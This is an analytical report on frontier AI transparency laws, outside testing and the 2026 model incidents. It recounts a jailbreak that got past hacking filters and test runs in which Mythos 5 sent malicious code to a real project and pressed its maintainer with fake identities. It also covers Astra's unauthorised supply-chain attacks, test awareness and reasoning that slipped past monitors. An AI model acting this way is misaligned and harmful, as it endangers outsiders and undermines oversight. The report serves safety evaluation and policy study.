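Neither state requires any particular test. Developers summarise the assessments that their own frameworks call for, so a company with an undemanding framework can publish a report with little in it. New York sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, so one as short as xAI's eight-page card could in principle comply. Developers also don't have to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, which the European Code does require.

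New York lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This rule partly addresses the complaint that readers cannot tell what a card omits. It applies only to passages a company wrote and then removed, not to tests it never ran or never wrote up.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
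|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary | Framework and summaries of assessments | Framework and summaries of assessments |
| What only officials get | The full model report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
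| When the release report is due | By market launch, with a short extension possible | At or before release | At or before release |
| Internal use | Part of the continuing assessment | Regular summaries, normally every three months | The same |
| Outside testing | Expected, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | The same |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
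| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The rules on internal use also cover models that never get a system card. New York's quarterly summaries will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator and are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials will therefore learn something about models like Anthropic's Model 2, but the public will still depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

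### What counts as a catastrophe

California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

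The harm must be large enough, and the model must cause it in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

The second of these covers a billion-dollar hack that a model carries out alone, but it might not cover one in which a criminal closely directs the model, because the model is then arguably acting under human oversight. Anthropic's two hacking tiers make a similar distinction between assisted and independent operations. A company that assessed only the risks in the legal definition could overlook the kind of misuse that its filters are mainly meant to stop.

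The state laws also leave out harm that builds up across many separate incidents, such as bad answers to suicidal users. New York excludes information that people could easily find without a model, and losses in share value. The European definition is broader and less precise. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, and to look for other systemic risks.

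New York gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in California, but its definition of such an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody physically and were taking a hacking test at the time. Lawyers could argue over whether a similar breach must be reported, which is a weakness in a rule meant to give early warning.

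### Why companies keep two frameworks

The new laws help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework as well as a voluntary one. A single document can cover several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write one, drawing mainly on the European Code and also on SB 53. But the risks listed in the laws differ from those in the companies' own policies. The European list is a likely reason that Anthropic's compliance framework has thresholds for hacking and manipulation, which its voluntary policy lacks.

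In New York, the attorney general can also seek a fine if a large developer fails to do what its published framework promises. Companies could previously drop such commitments without penalty. The risk of a fine makes the commitments enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the Frontier Governance Framework. That omission would fit this pattern, though it doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

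The law still partly covers a promise that a developer moves to the voluntary document. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever they appear, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably protect a company that honestly overlooked a gap in its safeguards, but it would not protect one that knew about the gap and called the risk very low.

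### How much the penalties can hurt

New York's legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the new maximum for a first violation is 0.005% of a year's revenue.

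The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. *Article 101* of the Act allows the European Commission to fine companies for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving it misleading information, or refusing it access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

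Apart from any fine, a lawsuit by a state attorney general would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, and could bring internal documents into court. But only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, so a person harmed by a model cannot use it to claim that the model's risk assessment was inadequate, though other laws may allow a claim.

The states impose fines for a missing report, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise, but not for releasing a dangerous model as such. The Commission's powers go further and have included recalling a model since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The US government had no comparable statute when it decided to act against Fable 5.

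### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

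The concern was a jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new.

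That is a good argument about this jailbreak but a weaker one about the safeguards as a whole, because a method that gets past a filter to do something harmless may sometimes be adapted to do something worse. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would let through only those. There was also no known universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress towards one before launch.

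The government never published its side in comparable detail. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, quotes an official who said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. The official wanted the models restricted until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take several weeks. This reason is separate from the faulty filter, so repairing the jailbreak would not have addressed it. Anthropic's notice does not mention any request to pause.

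Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the suspension looks weak. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially on access by foreigners. The order was about foreign nationals,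 who could use Fable 5 again after it ended.

### A release power without a release law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. (Howard Lutnick is the commerce secretary.)

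*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that the order was lawful. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Export rules treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code.

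The department's best reply is that access could still transfer some of the technology, because a rival could use distillation, training its own model on Fable 5's answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because export rules don't treat releasing finished software as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the software to the code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

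Whatever a court might decide about the order, Anthropic obeyed it within hours and withdrew a model available to hundreds of millions of people. In practice, the government can therefore override a developer's judgment that its model is safe. The government did not have to identify an error in the 319-page system card to issue the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the rules did not require them to. Acting quickly is an advantage if a model is dangerous, because misuse continues during a review. But reviewers outside the bureau might have asked early on whether weaker models could do the same thing,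 which Anthropic could test in days.

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments had no shared way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon method would score near zero on added ability but possibly high on ease of use, since it took little more than a simple request. The June draft does not settle how to combine the four scores, so two people using it could still reach opposite conclusions.

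### Should a government approve models first?

An executive order of 2 June had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

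Companies are under some pressure to follow the voluntary scheme. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow it. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required approval.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would remedy an obvious weakness of system cards, which is that the company selling the model decides whether it is safe. A government can also draw on secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse models. Judging by the events in June, the alternative to a formal power may be an informal one, with no published standard and little chance to object beforehand. Gregory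 Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is increasingly made in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all.

One objection to letting a regulator block or recall models concerns the standard it would use. Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything. Blocking a model also harms the people it would have protected, and Axios reported that the suspension had set back the cyber defences of allied countries. Kessler himself told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

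A government could learn little in 30 days, which both sides have to take into account. It could try to bypass the filters and rerun the automated tests, as outside testers already do in less time. It could not repeat the eight-week laboratory trial that found that the models of 2025 helped beginners little, so officials would have the same uncertain evidence about biological weapons as the company. Companies have usually responded to such uncertainty by adding filters and releasing the model, but a law could direct officials to treat it as a reason to wait.

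## Who checks the assessments, and how have they held up?

Outsiders usually need the developer's consent to test a model before its release, and the developer decides which version they get and for how long. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to develop a new one for whatever is unusual about the model.

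UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. The government says the institute's job is to test leading AI systems before and after deployment and help developers strengthen their safeguards. It gets deeper access than most outside testers. Developers let it switch off the filters that block hacking requests, and when it studies misbehaviour, it also reads models' full written reasoning, which customers usually see only in summary.

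Control over publication varies too. UK AISI, METR and SecureBio write their own reports, so they can publicly disagree with a developer. OpenAI's card includes only OpenAI's own summary of Irregular's results on Astra, and xAI did not name the outsiders who tested Grok 4.20.

### A result that came after the launch

UK AISI began testing Astra before its release but could not finish in time. OpenAI started releasing the model on 3 September, with a system card that described it as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

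The institute later published figures for eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It ran 100 simulated hacking exercises several times each and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Astra did so in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. OpenAI's test with a planted shortcut had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

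Astra's awareness of the simulation may explain part of the difference. In 89% of the UK runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. That may have made Astra careless, so the 32% rate could be higher than it would be outside a test. UK AISI measured 12% for Astra in another version of the exercise, so the rate also depends on the set-up. But the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real.

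OpenAI also based its view that Astra is better aligned on replayed coding work and several other tests, so one contrary result does not overturn it. But the result weakens that view, because two reasonable tests of a model stuck on a hard hacking problem gave opposite rankings. People who adopted Astra in its first 25 days could read OpenAI's conclusion but not the institute's full findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

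METR sometimes reviews a developer's argument instead of testing its model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had received for any earlier evaluation, along with drafts both with and without redactions. METR could therefore judge whether the redactions hid anything important, which ordinary readers of a risk report cannot do.

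In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It assessed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and found that the later one generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February case that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This objection to the argument does not by itself imply that the risk was high.

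Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to the criticism. On 8 May, METR published its original review, an updated review that took the planned changes into account, and a list of the differences between the two. It also promised a further review if the final public text differed in ways that mattered. But Anthropic had given its partners Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, and that model was more capable than any the argument covered.

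thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

### The case for audits

An auditor could choose what to inspect, whereas a tester examines the model the developer supplies and a reviewer examines the argument the developer has written. An auditor might have found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off.

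Auditors with the private access that Brundage and colleagues propose could also look at how a company reached its decision. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and outsiders know this only because the company later said so.

Developers have reason to worry about giving auditors confidential information. An auditor might see how a model could help with a weapon, where a company's security is weak, or how fast its research is going. Recent investigations suggest that this problem is manageable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason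 than the companies to hide a problem.

The delay that outside audits cause is a harder problem. After its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, lasting an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after Astra. An eight-week audit before every launch would take up most of that time, and a company that waited for one would fall behind its competitors if they didn't.

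Auditors could instead examine a company's procedures throughout the year and run only short tests at each launch. That would have been a good way to find the gap in Anthropic's filters, which lasted eleven months, but it would be less likely to catch a fault that first appeared in one new model. The auditor's independence would also depend on the contract. Anthropic and METR can extend their investigation only if both agree, so Anthropic could let it lapse before METR considered it finished.

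### Grading the companies

Comparative ratings require less access than an audit, because graders can work largely from what companies publish and from their answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas and converts letter grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had graded eight of the same companies seven months earlier. In that edition, no company's safety framework earned more than a C+, and the frameworks of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed.

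| Area | Anthropic, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | OpenAI, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+, C+ | C+, C | C, C |
| Risk assessment | B, C+ | B, C+ | C+, C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+, B- | C+, C+ | C+, C |
| Information sharing | A-, B+ | B, B- | C, B- |

OpenAI's overall grade fell in July, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. Anthropic's score changed by 0.01. The risk assessment grades fell further, and the letter grades alone do not show why. The companies may have tested less well, or the graders may have expected more of them as their models became more dangerous. The institute also increased its indicators of current harms from seven to nine in July, so the overall scores from before and after the change are not quite comparable.

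xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a broader finding, that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went up after it had turned some of its most demanding commitments into recommendations for the industry. Its new risk reports may have earned it credit. Whatever the reason, a single grade for a framework can combine a gain in openness with a loss in obligation.

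An index of this kind helps readers find what a company has not written down or disclosed. It can also put pressure on companies near the bottom, since their customers can see that others do better. But it cannot measure whether safeguards work or tests are sound. A company could earn full marks for describing a filter that it had accidentally switched off. Averages also hide the individual grades that matter most for a release. In July, for example, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for its plans against existential risk.

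### Late, missing and corrected cards

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a late card. Google released an experimental version of the model in late March 2025 and published the card that Fortune's expert found meagre about three weeks later. People were using one of the strongest models of the time before they could read anything substantial about its dangers.

Cards for the main releases of 2026 came out more promptly. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on the day its partners got access, and OpenAI published the cards for Astra and GPT-6.2 on their launch days. Evidence that arrives after launch has become a bigger problem than late cards. UK AISI had not finished its work on Astra by launch, and it was another six days before OpenAI explained more fully what its alignment tests could not establish.

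Corrections are a sign that somebody is still checking, but they can be hard to use. On 22 September, 19 days after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its HealthBench tests of medical answers because of a faulty set-up. The change log includes the date and the cause but not the old scores, so a reader who had not saved the original card could not tell from the log whether the error had made Astra look better or worse. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. A difference between two cards can therefore reflect a changed model, a changed test or a corrected mistake.

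Anthropic has corrected a risk rating as well as a score. After publishing the Fable 5 card, it changed a rating in the summary from "low" to "very low", one step down on its scale. Because the ratings are only words, readers have to rely on the company to say which one it meant.

### The July 2026 test

In June 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as very low. A test in July cast doubt on that rating. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to compare a new simulated computer network with one it already used. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

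UK AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. However, agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

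Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

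The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that the margin had sometimes been narrow, because the attacks failed due to human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. It also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider it.

Anthropic's first public response was mostly about testing. The company said in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely. By October, it also saw the incident as a problem with the model. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted the same nine runs and judged the model's conduct severely dishonest.

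### Did the model believe its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would mainly reflect a fault in the test. The models in the three earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July had some reason to think so, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the UK agents were given no such assurance.

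Järviniemi and colleagues tested the defence by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took the summary that Mythos 5 would have had of its work just before submitting the code, and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue from there, and in others they asked it directly about the situation.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. While working on the task, however, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with 16 facts added. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Ignorance therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the model could draw the right conclusion when asked but did not act on it during the task.

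Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. Most often, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the test's designers had invented the maintainer, but many human programmers keep such a file. Occasionally it cited the 2026 date, but the year really was 2026. Because every invalid argument they found supported continuing the attack, the researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning".

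This conclusion depends heavily on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training process.

Their 100 simulated exercises make it unlikely that the July incident was a freak event:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders | Main reason it gave when it held back |
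|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

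GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it assessed an attack as difficult. That is much less reassuring than the same result from a model that objected to the attack. The attack rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but nobody can yet say how much of the improvement is genuine. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

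### Was the June rating wrong?

The incident does not prove that the June rating of "very low" was wrong. The rating concerned the chance that misalignment would contribute to a catastrophe, and one failed attempt to slip code into a software project is far less serious than that. Members of the public were also using Fable 5 with filters that the test lacked. The partners who received Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards were closer to the test conditions, although UK AISI says the exact configurations it tested are not commercially available.

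The July test shows that Anthropic had less reason to be confident in the rating than it thought. The company already knew that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In the July test, the model also engaged in sustained deception of strangers, which UK AISI had never seen a model attempt. If Mythos 5 attacks in 60% of suitable exercises and the runs are independent, three runs have a 94% chance of revealing this tendency, so bad luck is a poor explanation for missing it. A suitable test could have produced the same evidence in June.

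Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. The report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July, ten days before the first unauthorised action in the UK test, so that incident cannot be the whole reason for the change. ai.rud.is links the change to hacking incidents that occurred in Anthropic's own lightly monitored traffic. Raising the rating a step to account for uncertainty was a reasonable response to learning that the company's assessment could miss serious misbehaviour.

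Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own incidents, which found that a monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. A model that first reasons its way to the conclusion that an attack is allowed may therefore evade a monitor without trying to hide. In the August report's terms, this increases the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, which affects how much uncertainty to add.

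Anthropic also raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but for a different reason. That rating was wrong the day Anthropic published it, because the contractor platforms were already running without filters. An audit might have corrected that error, but an audit of existing records might have found nothing for Mythos 5, because nobody had yet run the right test.

Running that test safely is now harder. UK AISI has said it will restrict internet access, monitor evaluations as they happen, and check that agents can solve their tasks as intended. These changes protect outsiders, but a model can more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test. Astra was so aware of being in a simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replays of the incident. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.
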